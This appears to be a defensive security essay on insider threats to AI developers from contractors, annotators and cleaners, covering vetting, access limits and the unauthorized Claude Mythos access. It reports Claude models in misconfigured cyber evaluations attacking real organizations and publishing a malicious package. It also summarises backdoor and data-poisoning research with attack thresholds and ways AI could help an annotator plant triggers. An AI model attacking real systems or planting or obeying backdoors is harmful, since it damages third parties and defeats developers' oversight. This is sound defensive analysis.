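Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted it to about 50 organizations because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement.

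Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems that an outside company runs for its work with Anthropic. As of April 22, it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It did not confirm who the users were or how they got in.

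Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* describes a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. According to Bloomberg's unnamed source, one person worked for an Anthropic contractor and had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software. The source said the group made an educated guess about Mythos's online location based on the format Anthropic had used for other models, and that the Mercor breach had revealed details of that format.

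SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the source supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration. That is good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but much weaker evidence of how the group got access. Later retellings also differ. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the worker opened the model to colleagues, whereas Bloomberg's extract describes members of a Discord channel.

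If Bloomberg's source is right, the attack took little skill. The group used internet search tools common among security researchers and guessed a name from a pattern. Ram Varadarajan, whose company Acalvio sells security software, told SiliconANGLE that it took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". The members were enthusiasts who already knew a lot about how AI companies release models, and the contractor's job was to test models. It is therefore unclear whether anyone involved counts as a non-engineering insider, though an annotator with the same permissions and contacts could presumably have done the same.

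There is no report that AI helped them. The group ran bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that companies had carelessly posted, but such bots can be very simple. A chatbot could have suggested likely names for the new model, but anyone who had seen the earlier models' names could have done the same.

The contractor's permission probably mattered more than guessing the address. Bloomberg called the permission crucial, and a stranger with the right address might well have got nothing. This is a case of wider reach in the earlier model of an attack, because access granted for one purpose apparently opened a model that Anthropic had meant for a small group of companies. The source claimed that it also opened other unreleased Anthropic models.

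About two weeks passed between the first access and the article. Anthropic's reference to a "report" suggests that it learned of the access from Bloomberg, although the company has not said so. The users told Bloomberg that they had avoided questions about hacking and had asked for things like simple websites, partly to escape notice. Monitoring for dangerous requests would have had trouble finding them. Checking whether each account was allowed to use Mythos would not depend on what the users typed.

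David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 5,000 people have access and one in 2,000 would share it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 92 percent, assuming nothing stops a willing person. A developer can therefore trust nearly everyone with access and still expect a leak.

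Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation. Later in 2026 the White House restricted access to Mythos, partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used the model, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. That claim comes from one unnamed person, who did not identify the group or explain how it got access. No public information connects the group's suspected access to the contractor.

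### Mistakes at a testing company

Evaluators can also do damage accidentally. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests built by Irregular, a company that designs hacking exercises for AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected.

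In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude couldn't reach the simulated company, so it found the real one online, attacked it and eventually got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

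The earliest of these incidents was in April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in late July. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed either. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found four evaluations, all built by the same partner, in which models had reached the open internet. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, describes the fourth as another case of unauthorized access to others' systems. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, writes that incidents at OpenAI and Meta reportedly involved the same vendor, which would be unsurprising in a field with few specialists.

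Nobody has suggested that anyone at Irregular acted maliciously. The incidents matter here because the models supplied all of the hacking skill. They ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts on its public products, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. A malicious employee of a testing company could cause harm without knowing how to attack anything if he could leave a connection open and let the model continue its exercise. He would have little control over whom it attacked and would leave a transcript behind, but he could say afterward that he had made a mistake.

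Anthropic now wants test environments to meet the same security standard as any other system that runs its models. The incidents show that a contract and a statement in a prompt are poor substitutes for checking the connection.

### How an annotator's answer changes a model

Annotators need no extra access to corrupt the data, because their job is to submit it. The effect of a bad submission depends on how the developer uses it.

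Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. Annotators contribute little to this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, they write prompts and example answers, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely, whether they are good or bad.

Rankings take a less direct route. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators look at two answers and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives each answer a score. A common formula turns two scores into the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

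*Probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being picked. If the annotator picks B, training raises B's score and lowers A's. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

One dishonest ranking has little effect if hundreds of honest rankings on similar questions outweigh it. Researchers who study data poisoning therefore usually work with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd word. Honest annotators never use the word, so none of their rankings contradict the dishonest ones. The model also behaves normally in tests that don't include the trigger.

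### Experiments with poisoned rankings

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied what a malicious annotator could do to RLHF. They added a secret word to harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as better. They wanted the model to comply with any harmful request containing the word, including requests unlike those in the poisoned data.

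The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons reduced its accuracy at recognizing the harmful answer from 75 to 44 percent when the word was present. The main model was much harder to corrupt. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to poison about 5 percent of the data for the backdoor to survive both steps. Those models are old and small by today's standards, so the 5 percent figure shouldn't be used as a safety threshold.

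Another training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), can be easier to poison. It skips the separate reward model and trains the main model directly on the comparisons. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan et al., 2024) found that poisoning as little as 0.5 percent of the data could be enough for an attack to succeed with DPO, compared with at least 4 percent for the standard form of RLHF. The 0.5 percent figure came from poisoning the most influential comparisons. An ordinary annotator couldn't pick those out of the whole dataset, because he labels whatever arrives in his queue.

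### The 250-document result

If an attacker has to poison a fixed percentage of the data, large developers can be reassured, because poisoning 5 percent of a huge dataset takes a lot of work. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence that a percentage may be the wrong measure for other stages of training. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the largest more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

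About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model of any of the four sizes, but 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of the training text. The extra clean text did not weaken the attack, presumably because none of it contained the trigger.

The backdoor in the main experiment made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure and not very dangerous. Nobody knows whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for much larger models, or for subtler behavior such as writing insecure code. The researchers also ran smaller experiments in which they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The fine-tuning result is the relevant one for annotators, because many of them write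 fine-tuning examples. They have no particular advantage in poisoning pretraining data, since anyone can put a document on the web in the hope that it ends up there.

Later training can also remove a backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, then gave the models the usual fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. The fourth, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not persist, possibly because safety training deals with such requests directly and may have overwritten the behavior.

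| Stage | What annotators supply | How much poison the experiments needed | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Usually nothing | About 250 documents | The backdoor only produced gibberish, and later training may weaken it |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts and written answers | A roughly constant number of examples | Small datasets compared with commercial ones |
| RLHF with a reward model | Comparisons | About 5 percent of comparisons | Models from 2023, with up to 13 billion parameters |
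| DPO | Comparisons | As little as 0.5 percent | The attacker could choose which comparisons to poison |

The studies differ in their models, their triggers and the behavior the researchers tried to plant, so the table is only a rough comparison of the stages. Rando and Tramèr did not test whether the share of comparisons that must be poisoned falls as the total number grows, so a fixed number might be enough there too.

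### How many annotators would have to collude

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 examples from 200 annotators, each of whom supplies 500, or 0.5 percent of the total. If an attack requires poisoning 5 percent of the data, or 5,000 examples, ten annotators have to collude and poison everything they submit. If the attack needs only 250 poisoned examples, one annotator could supply them by poisoning half of what he submits.

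An annotator who puts the same odd word in every submission is likely to attract attention, so the table also gives numbers for annotators who poison a fifth of their work. It also includes a dataset ten times as large, with ten times as many annotators.

| Poison needed | 100,000 examples, all of each person's work | 100,000 examples, a fifth of each person's work | 1 million examples, a fifth of each person's work |
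|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 10 people | 50 people | 500 people |
| 0.5 percent | 1 person | 5 people | 50 people |
| 250 examples | 1 person | 3 people | 3 people |

A larger workforce protects the developer when an attack must corrupt a percentage of the data, because each person's share shrinks, but it increases the risk when an attack needs only a fixed number of corrupted examples. If one annotator in 1,000 would sabotage the data, a workforce of 200 has an 18 percent chance of including at least one such person, and a workforce of 2,000 has an 86 percent chance. The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, as it was in the earlier calculation.

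The calculation counts accounts rather than people, though, and one person might run several accounts instead of recruiting colleagues who could report him. Having to do ten people's work used to be a serious obstacle to running ten accounts. An AI assistant could do most of that work, which would leave the labelling firm's identity checks as the remaining obstacle.

### What AI adds to sabotage

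AI helps most with written examples. An annotator's work reaches the training data only if it gets past reviewers, who reject answers that are clumsy, repetitive or wrong. Someone writing in his third language, or outside his field, might have struggled to produce 250 good answers with something hidden in them. A current assistant can write varied, fluent text in any style the instructions require and keep it consistent over hundreds of examples. It may refuse if the user explains what the examples are for, but most of the examples would look like ordinary answers.

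AI-written text is a poor warning sign because honest annotators produce it too. A developer that investigated every annotator who used a language model would mostly find people trying to save time. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that between 33 and 46 percent of crowd workers used one to complete a summarizing task. The share may well be higher now, because AI assistants have improved a great deal since then.

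AI adds much less for rankings. Choosing the worse of two answers takes one click, and the annotator has already learned on the job how to tell which is worse. AI could help him rank the rest of his queue accurately and so keep a good rating, but a competent annotator can do that anyway.

An assistant can also explain the published research to an annotator who has never heard of a backdoor, but he would still lack most of the information he needs about the developer. He usually can't find out which of his examples the company will use, at what stage, or even for which model. The company may discard half of them as duplicates or hold some back as test questions. It may give the same comparison to several people and keep only the answers they agree on. It may then train the model further in ways that weaken whatever he planted. Souly and colleagues avoided these problems because they controlled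 the whole training process.

He also gets almost no feedback. He might wait months for a model's release before he could type in his trigger, and if nothing happened, neither he nor an AI assistant could tell why. If he still worked at the same firm, he could try again on the next model, but he would learn slowly.

Finally, a backdoor is useful only to someone who plans to use it or sell it. An annotator who is angry about his pay can do harm more quickly by submitting careless work or giving the instructions to a journalist. A foreign government might be more patient and have more use for a trigger that makes a rival's model misbehave. But a government working with an annotator could supply the poisoned examples itself, with or without AI.

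### Finding the damage afterward

If a backdoor gets into a finished model, the developer may have great difficulty finding it. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on the problem in a program called TrojAI. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to examine a trained model. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but works much less well on large models. The other works backward to find an input that triggers the hidden behavior. This second method was arguably more successful, but it takes a lot of computing power.

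Neither is adequate for today's language models. The number of possible prompts is too large to search, and a trigger can be an idea or a turn in the conversation as well as a word. Reese and colleagues also found that models develop similar weaknesses from misleading patterns in ordinary data, so a suspicious result doesn't prove sabotage. Nobody has a reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance.

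TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organizations get theirs from someone else and can't inspect the training data. A developer with its own annotators, however, has the examples and should have a record of who submitted each one. If it learns that an annotator was dishonest, it can pull out all of his work and look for a pattern, which is far easier than searching a model's weights for an unknown trigger. This works only if the labelling firm and its subcontractors kept accurate records and the account belonged to the person named on it.

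### No public case of a malicious annotator

There appears to be no public case of an annotator deliberately planting a backdoor in a commercial language model. The nearest well-known case of sabotage involved an intern on a technical team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had fired him for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. He reportedly tampered with code, so he did not need to hide anything in the data.

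Sabotage can go unnoticed more easily than theft, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that it is rare. A thief who wants money eventually has to contact a buyer or a victim, as the people who paid Coinbase's agents did. A backdoor can stay unused in a model until the company retires the model. Labelling firms also often dismiss people for poor work, and a saboteur whose examples failed a quality check would look like a careless annotator. Some attempts may therefore have failed without anyone recognizing them, although it's at least as likely that hardly anyone has tried.

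## Vetting people who are hired by someone else

A developer may not know the names of its annotators, because a labelling firm or one of its subcontractors hired them. The same is often true of cleaners and contract guards. Developers usually check their own engineers thoroughly and accept a supplier's assurance about everyone else.

A résumé with no programming on it used to be some evidence that the person couldn't carry out a technical attack. AI has weakened that evidence, so employers have more reason to look at someone's honesty and circumstances as well as their training.

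### What the checks can reveal

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and right to work | A forged document or an invented name | A real identity that someone has stolen or borrowed |
| Criminal record | Convictions in the places searched | Crimes that nobody prosecuted, and often convictions abroad |
| Employment history | Invented jobs, long gaps, sometimes a dismissal | Misconduct that a former employer kept quiet |
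| Finances | Large debts, sometimes unexplained wealth | Relatives' debts, or debts that come later |
| Conflicts of interest | A second job with a competitor, declared ties to a foreign government | Anything the person conceals |

Standard commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda for the field that drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere. These checks can't show whether someone is open to blackmail over money or in contact with a foreign intelligence service. Investigations for a US government security clearance also cover finances, foreign travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media.

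Even a perfect investigation can't reveal a decision a person hasn't made yet. Abouammo had worked at Twitter for about a year before a Saudi prince's aide gave him the watch, and nothing public suggests a check on his first day would have found a problem. Someone can also come under pressure years after joining, for example through a threat to a relative.

### Job title or reach

A developer could instead base the depth of each check on what the person can access. A guard with a master key would get a deeper check than a software engineer who works on the company's public website. Gekker and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which a person's internal clearance level matches or exceeds the sensitivity of the information they can access.

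AI strengthens the argument for basing vetting on reach rather than job title. A job title was a rough guide to skill as well as access, and AI has made it a worse guide to skill. The employer also controls reach and can record it, but can't easily find out what a cleaner could do with an AI agent at home.

Matching the depth of each check to the person's access can also be much cheaper than checking everyone deeply. Suppose a basic check costs $50 and a deep one $1,000. Deep checks on 5,000 non-engineers would cost $5 million. If only 250 of them have access to anything sensitive, checking those 250 deeply and giving the rest basic checks would cost $487,500. Closing rooms and folders to people who don't need them would save more money, because fewer people would need deep checks.

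But companies often don't know what their staff can reach. An office assistant may have access to research folders that somebody shared too widely three years ago, and a vetting policy won't cover access that nobody knows about. Reach also changes whenever someone covers for a colleague, while job titles rarely change and are easy to administer. Skill still matters too. In the earlier invented example of an attack on server memory, a technician with AI was almost six times as likely to succeed as a cleaner with AI.

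The fairest objection to vetting people by what they can reach is that cleaners have keys to nearly every room, so some of the lowest-paid people in the building could face the most intrusive checks. A developer can avoid much of this by basing the check on where people work. Anyone who enters the research floor unescorted, whether a cleaner or a vice president, would need the deeper check, and cleaners who work elsewhere would not. With that change, reach seems the better starting point, provided that the company first finds out what people can actually get to.

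### Five malicious people among 5,000

Even a good screen would mostly flag innocent people, because so few workers intend harm. Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 non-engineers are malicious, and a screen catches half of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On average it would flag 2.5 malicious people and about 250 innocent ones, so about 1 percent of the people it flagged would be malicious. The table compares this screen with three alternatives. All the numbers are invented.

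| Screen | Malicious people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half, wrongly flags 5 percent | 2.5 | 250 | 1 percent |
| Catches 90 percent, wrongly flags 5 percent | 4.5 | 250 | 1.8 percent |
| Catches half, wrongly flags 0.5 percent | 2.5 | 25 | 9 percent |
| First screen, then a closer look at those it flagged | 2 | 12 | 14 percent |

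In the last row, the closer look catches 80 percent of the malicious people who reach it and again wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent. It clears most of the innocent people, but the company now catches only two of the five malicious ones. Making the screen much better at catching malicious people barely changes the share of flags that are right, because the innocent people it flags still outnumber the malicious ones by more than 50 to one.

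A company that rejected everyone flagged by the first screen would turn away about 250 honest workers and still have 2.5 malicious ones. The proportion of malicious workers would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,900.

Limiting access can prevent more attacks than screening. In the earlier model of successful attacks, non-engineers with AI and wide reach carried out 0.075 successful attacks a year. Screening out half of those willing to attack would cut that to 0.0375. Closing the research folders, which lowers reach from 0.25 to 0.05, would cut it to 0.015 without accusing anyone. Doing both would cut it to 0.0075. Screening is therefore useful in addition to access limits but is a poor replacement for them.

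### Whether vetting reduces harm

There appears to be no controlled trial of vetting, since no employer wants to let in a randomly chosen group of people unchecked. Researchers mostly study insiders who have been caught, and those cases may not be typical.

The *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013), from the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, examined more than 120 British insider cases. Only 6 percent of the insiders had joined their organization intending to abuse their access. About three-quarters decided to do so on their own after they were hired, and others were recruited by someone outside. Poor screening before employment was one of the weaknesses common at the affected organizations. This suggests that screening helps, but the study had no comparison group of similar organizations without an insider case.

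In the study, 88 percent of the insiders were permanent employees, 7 percent were contractors, and the rest were agency or temporary staff. The study did not compare these shares with the number of people in each group, so they don't prove that contractors are safer, but they do give a developer a reason not to assume that contractors are riskier.

Criminal records are a weak guide to sabotage. Keeney and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 49 insiders who had sabotaged computer systems and found that about 30 percent had previously been arrested. Brame and colleagues (2012) estimated that about the same share of Americans have been arrested by age 23, so an arrest record would hardly have distinguished the saboteurs from other people. Convictions are rarer than arrests, and a fraud conviction is more relevant to a job handling customer data than an old driving offense.

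Government clearances fail against some spies. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft lists Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and the FBI's Robert Hanssen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that planted operatives are hard to detect and describe cleared staff as a more direct but imperfect defense.

### Which contractors the standards cover

A standard that requires checks on "staff" may not cover a cleaner employed by another company. RAND's 2026 measures for protecting research secrets mention contractors only occasionally.

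| RAND level | Example of a personnel measure | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidentiality agreements about research secrets | Staff with access to them |
| 2 | Removing access and recovering devices on departure | "Departing staff and contractors" |
| 3 | Background screening of new hires | "Relevant roles", such as sensitive research and security |
| 4 | Disclosing relationships that could create conflicts or a risk of coercion | Staff with access to the most sensitive secrets |
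| 5 | A government clearance or equivalent checks | People within a single national clearance system |

A contract guard might count as security personnel at level 3, but cleaning probably wouldn't count as a "relevant role" unless the developer chose to include it. For screening, departures and transfers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They do not cite PS-7, the catalog's control for external personnel.

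PS-7 requires an organization to set personnel security requirements for outside providers, put them in writing and monitor whether the providers comply. Providers must also report when a worker with a badge, credentials or system privileges leaves or moves to another job. This reporting rule would cover a cleaner who has a badge but no computer account. PS-7 doesn't prescribe a particular background check, and each organization sets its own reporting deadline, so two companies could both comply and have very different protection.

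The security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes background checks on "employees and contractors" who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased model weights or the systems that control access to them. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists these checks first among four measures in the chapter against insiders. AI developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Commission explains that the security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

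That wording could cover a cloud company's technician, but it would leave out most office cleaners and most annotators, who see a model's answers but can't read its weights. For cleaners, the Code relies more on restricting access than on background checks. It limits data centers and "other sensitive working environments" to people who need to be there. The background-check requirement also concerns weights, so it would not by itself cover a contractor whose only access is to research notes.

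In Britain, the National Protective Security Authority, which replaced the center behind the 2013 study, advises employers to assess the risks of each role and fit the checks to them. Under its approach, employers screen contractors to the same standard as employees with comparable access. This is closer than most of RAND's wording to vetting people by what they can reach.

Gekker and colleagues, who also refer to "employees and contractors", propose adapting government clearances for people who handle sensitive weights, training data, code or research. One option is to extend formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles. Another is to borrow parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Gekker works for Irregular, the company whose tests accidentally gave Claude an internet connection, so the contractors checked could include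 his coworkers at Irregular.

The experts consulted ranked the proposal tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not include it among their ten most important priorities. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could slow research, drive away talented people and leave too much depending on a few cleared employees.

Developers are already hiring people who know how intelligence services recruit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, relays Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Constantin describes the Anthropic jobs as watching the company's own staff, which would exclude most cleaners and annotators unless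 Anthropic counts its suppliers' workers as staff.

### Remote workers with false identities

A background check is no use if someone other than the person checked does the work. Gekker and colleagues note that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some use "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the employer's computers switched on so the workers appear to be there.

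In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who ran a laptop farm from her home, to eight and a half years in prison. The Justice Department said the scheme had used 68 stolen identities and deceived 309 American businesses. The workers mainly wanted wages for the North Korean government, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code and demanded money for it.

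KnowBe4, a company that trains people to recognize scams, reported in July 2024 that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer. He passed four video interviews. He also passed the background check because he used a real American's identity, and he supplied a photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 sent him a laptop, which began loading malware as soon as he received it. Its security team isolated the machine within about half an hour, and KnowBe4 says it lost no data.

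AI developers face similar applicants. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock-market listing in November 2026, wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Anthropic expected this to continue and also warned that foreign governments and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

Public cases mostly involve IT workers, but annotation has the same weakness and sometimes fewer safeguards. An annotator who works from home may never meet a manager. An impostor once had to be competent at the work, but an AI assistant can now do much of it for him. It can also help him answer an interviewer's written questions, which makes him harder to vet.

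Labelling firms can compare a worker's face with an identity document at hiring and again at unpredictable times afterward. They can also check whether several accounts share a computer or a bank account. These measures would catch somebody who had bought a login, but would be less useful against a worker who passed the face check and then let someone else take over. The checks also create a store of sensitive data, and the records that the Mercor breach allegedly exposed would be useful to an impostor.

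### From the contract to the last day

A developer's influence over a supplier's workers comes mostly from the contract. If the contract requires background checks but doesn't mention subcontractors, a labelling firm can pass the work to a company that does none. The developer should require every company in the chain to meet the same standard. It should also reserve the right to inspect samples of the evidence that checks were done, because a supplier that only has to sign a form once a year has little reason to spend money on them.

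The supplier should also give the developer a list of named workers. At an office, a receptionist or guard can compare each person's face with the photograph on the list. If the agency keeps a few vetted substitutes, the staff on duty won't have to choose between admitting an unchecked person and leaving the office uncleaned when a regular cleaner is ill. For annotators, the list should connect each account to one identified person, which would also help the developer trace poisoned examples.

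Gekker and colleagues recommend rechecking people periodically and whenever their access changes significantly. An annual recheck would detect a change in the person about six months late on average, and only if the change had left a record. Rechecks on promotion or transfer are easier to justify. A cleaner who moves from the lobby to the research floor gains new access even though her job title is the same.

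Removing access promptly is cheaper than most vetting and doesn't require anyone to judge a worker's character. Suppose a cleaning company holds 200 badges for a developer's offices and half of its workers leave each year. If it reports departures two weeks late, almost four former workers will have working badges at any given time. If it reports them the next day, there will usually be none. Most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study by Keeney and colleagues were former employees or contractors, so even a few working badges could matter.

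Finally, contractors need somewhere to report a suspicious offer. The employee in the Tesla case could tell his own company, but an outsourced worker might have only a team leader to tell, and the plaintiffs in the Coinbase case claim that team leaders took part in the theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for protected reporting channels for staff, starting at level 2. A developer could open its channel to suppliers' workers, publicize it in their languages and promise not to cancel a supplier's contract because one of its workers made a report.

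### Legal limits

Private employers can't simply copy a government clearance investigation. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer that buys a background report to get the person's written permission, and to give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Another federal law stops most private employers from using lie detectors, and the Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars questions about disabilities before a job offer. Gekker and colleagues accept that some parts of a clearance investigation won't transfer to unclassified work, and want governments to clarify what companies may do.

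A US employer that rejects everyone with a conviction may also break civil rights law if the rule disproportionately excludes some racial groups and isn't related to the job. Federal agencies have retreated from such cases since 2025, but workers can still sue. In England and Wales, an employer can request only a basic criminal record check for most jobs. This check leaves out "spent" convictions, which are old enough that the person no longer has to disclose them.

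Nationality is an especially poor substitute for individual checks. Montes, Hanssen and Chapman were all Americans. US law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over permanent residents and refugees unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A company that adopted RAND's level 5 voluntarily could therefore face legal trouble. Britain's Equality Act treats nationality as part of race.

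Screening for foreign contacts, as the clearance system does, also makes little sense for a global workforce, because nearly everyone an annotator in Nairobi knows would count as foreign to an American investigator. Some countries have no reliable national criminal register, and people who have worked informally may have no employer to confirm their history. A strict screen would reject many of these people for missing paperwork, which doesn't indicate whether they are honest.

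### Low-paid workers

Intrusive checks are harder to justify for people who gain little from the job. An engineer on a large salary may accept questions about his bank account, but Sama's poorly paid annotators in Kenya had much less reason to. Debt checks are also likely to flag more low-paid workers because more of them have trouble paying their bills. If low wages cause the debts, the employer would be treating workers as security risks because of how little it pays them.

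Developers can reduce the burden on workers without giving up checks. The supplier can hold the records and send the developer only a pass or fail, so that a worker's history doesn't circulate among several companies. Someone who fails should be able to see why and correct any mistake, since an error could keep her from working for every client that uses the same supplier. The supplier should also pay for the check and for the worker's time.

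How workers are paid and treated may matter more than anything in a background report. The low wages of Coinbase's offshore agents would have made the alleged payments for photographs more tempting. In the study by Keeney and colleagues, most of the saboteurs acted after a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with an employer. Heavy monitoring, including of how staff use AI, can also create resentment.

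The contract that requires background checks could also set minimum pay for the supplier's workers. Better wages wouldn't stop every insider, since some well-paid engineers have stolen from their employers, and there is no direct evidence of how much theft a pay minimum would prevent.

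## Limiting what each group can reach

Vetting and decent pay make it less likely that someone will want to do harm, but anyone who does still has whatever access the company gave them. Segmentation limits that access by dividing premises, networks and data so that each person can reach only what their job requires.

Companies have also relied, often unintentionally, on people not understanding what they can see. A recruiter is unlikely to steal from an unlabelled server, a folder with a meaningless name or a large, untidy codebase if she can't tell what it contains. AI weakens these ignorance-based controls because it can explain what she is looking at. Reach-based controls, such as a locked door or an account that can't open the folder, work just as well against someone who knows what they protect.

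Preferring reach-based controls is old advice. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to make protection depend on something easy to guard, such as a key or password, and never on an attacker's ignorance of how the system works. They also recommended giving each user only the access the job requires.

### Hard cases for the distinction

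An AI assistant has no way to know a random password, although passwords seem to be ignorance-based too, since anyone who knew one could log in. The assistant can supply general knowledge, such as how a server starts up or what an equation means, but not a fact that only the company has, unless the fact follows a pattern. The online address of Claude Mythos Preview apparently followed one, which is how outsiders could guess it.

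Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fourth security level includes a method for tracing leaks. The developer gives each team a slightly different version of a sensitive document, perhaps with one setting changed, and watches for that version to turn up elsewhere. An insider with one copy can't easily tell which setting is false, and his AI assistant probably can't either. If he had two teams' copies, he could easily find the difference by comparing them, so the method works best when nobody can reach more than one.

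The third level includes codewords that don't describe the research they stand for. A codeword doesn't protect a folder from someone who can open it, because an AI assistant can read the files and explain them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine codewords with account permissions, so the codeword only has to keep people who overhear it from learning what a team works on.

AI can also weaken access limits that depend on complicated software, because it is good at finding the flaws. According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, the security firm Hacktron AI says three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach some of the company's internal systems. The three were professionals, so the case is weak evidence of what a receptionist could do with the same model, but it is a better reason to choose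 simple barriers. A computer with no connection to the research network is harder to misuse than one that relies on a long list of rules to block the connection.

Logs and alarms, which expose an act instead of preventing it, also differ in how useful they remain when AI supplies the technical skill. Alarms that rely on clumsy mistakes become less useful, but a record of everyone who opened a file stays useful as long as somebody reads it.

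### A night cleaner's route through a research office

Suppose 40 researchers share an office floor with 12 whiteboards. A cleaner arrives at nine in the evening with a key that opens every room. For two hours she is alone with full whiteboards, papers on desks, pages forgotten in the printer and perhaps an unlocked computer. Over 250 working nights, that adds up to 500 hours and 3,000 chances to photograph a whiteboard. If the company considers this safe, it is relying on her not knowing which photographs would matter.

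Suppose the company now divides the office into zones. Her key still opens the lobby and ordinary offices at night, but her badge opens the research floor only between four and six in the afternoon, when people are working there. Before four, the researchers wipe their whiteboards and lock up their papers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a clean-desk rule like this at level 3, covering notebooks, conference-room whiteboards and printed pages. If the researchers forget one whiteboard in 20, she will pass 150 full ones a year instead of 3,000, and she will pass them while researchers are nearby.

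A cleaner who works during staffed hours could see and hear more than she did at night, because screens are on and people are talking. The researchers therefore have to pause sensitive conversations when she comes in, or she has to clean each room after its meeting ends. Privacy filters would also help, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend them at level 4 for screens near walkways.

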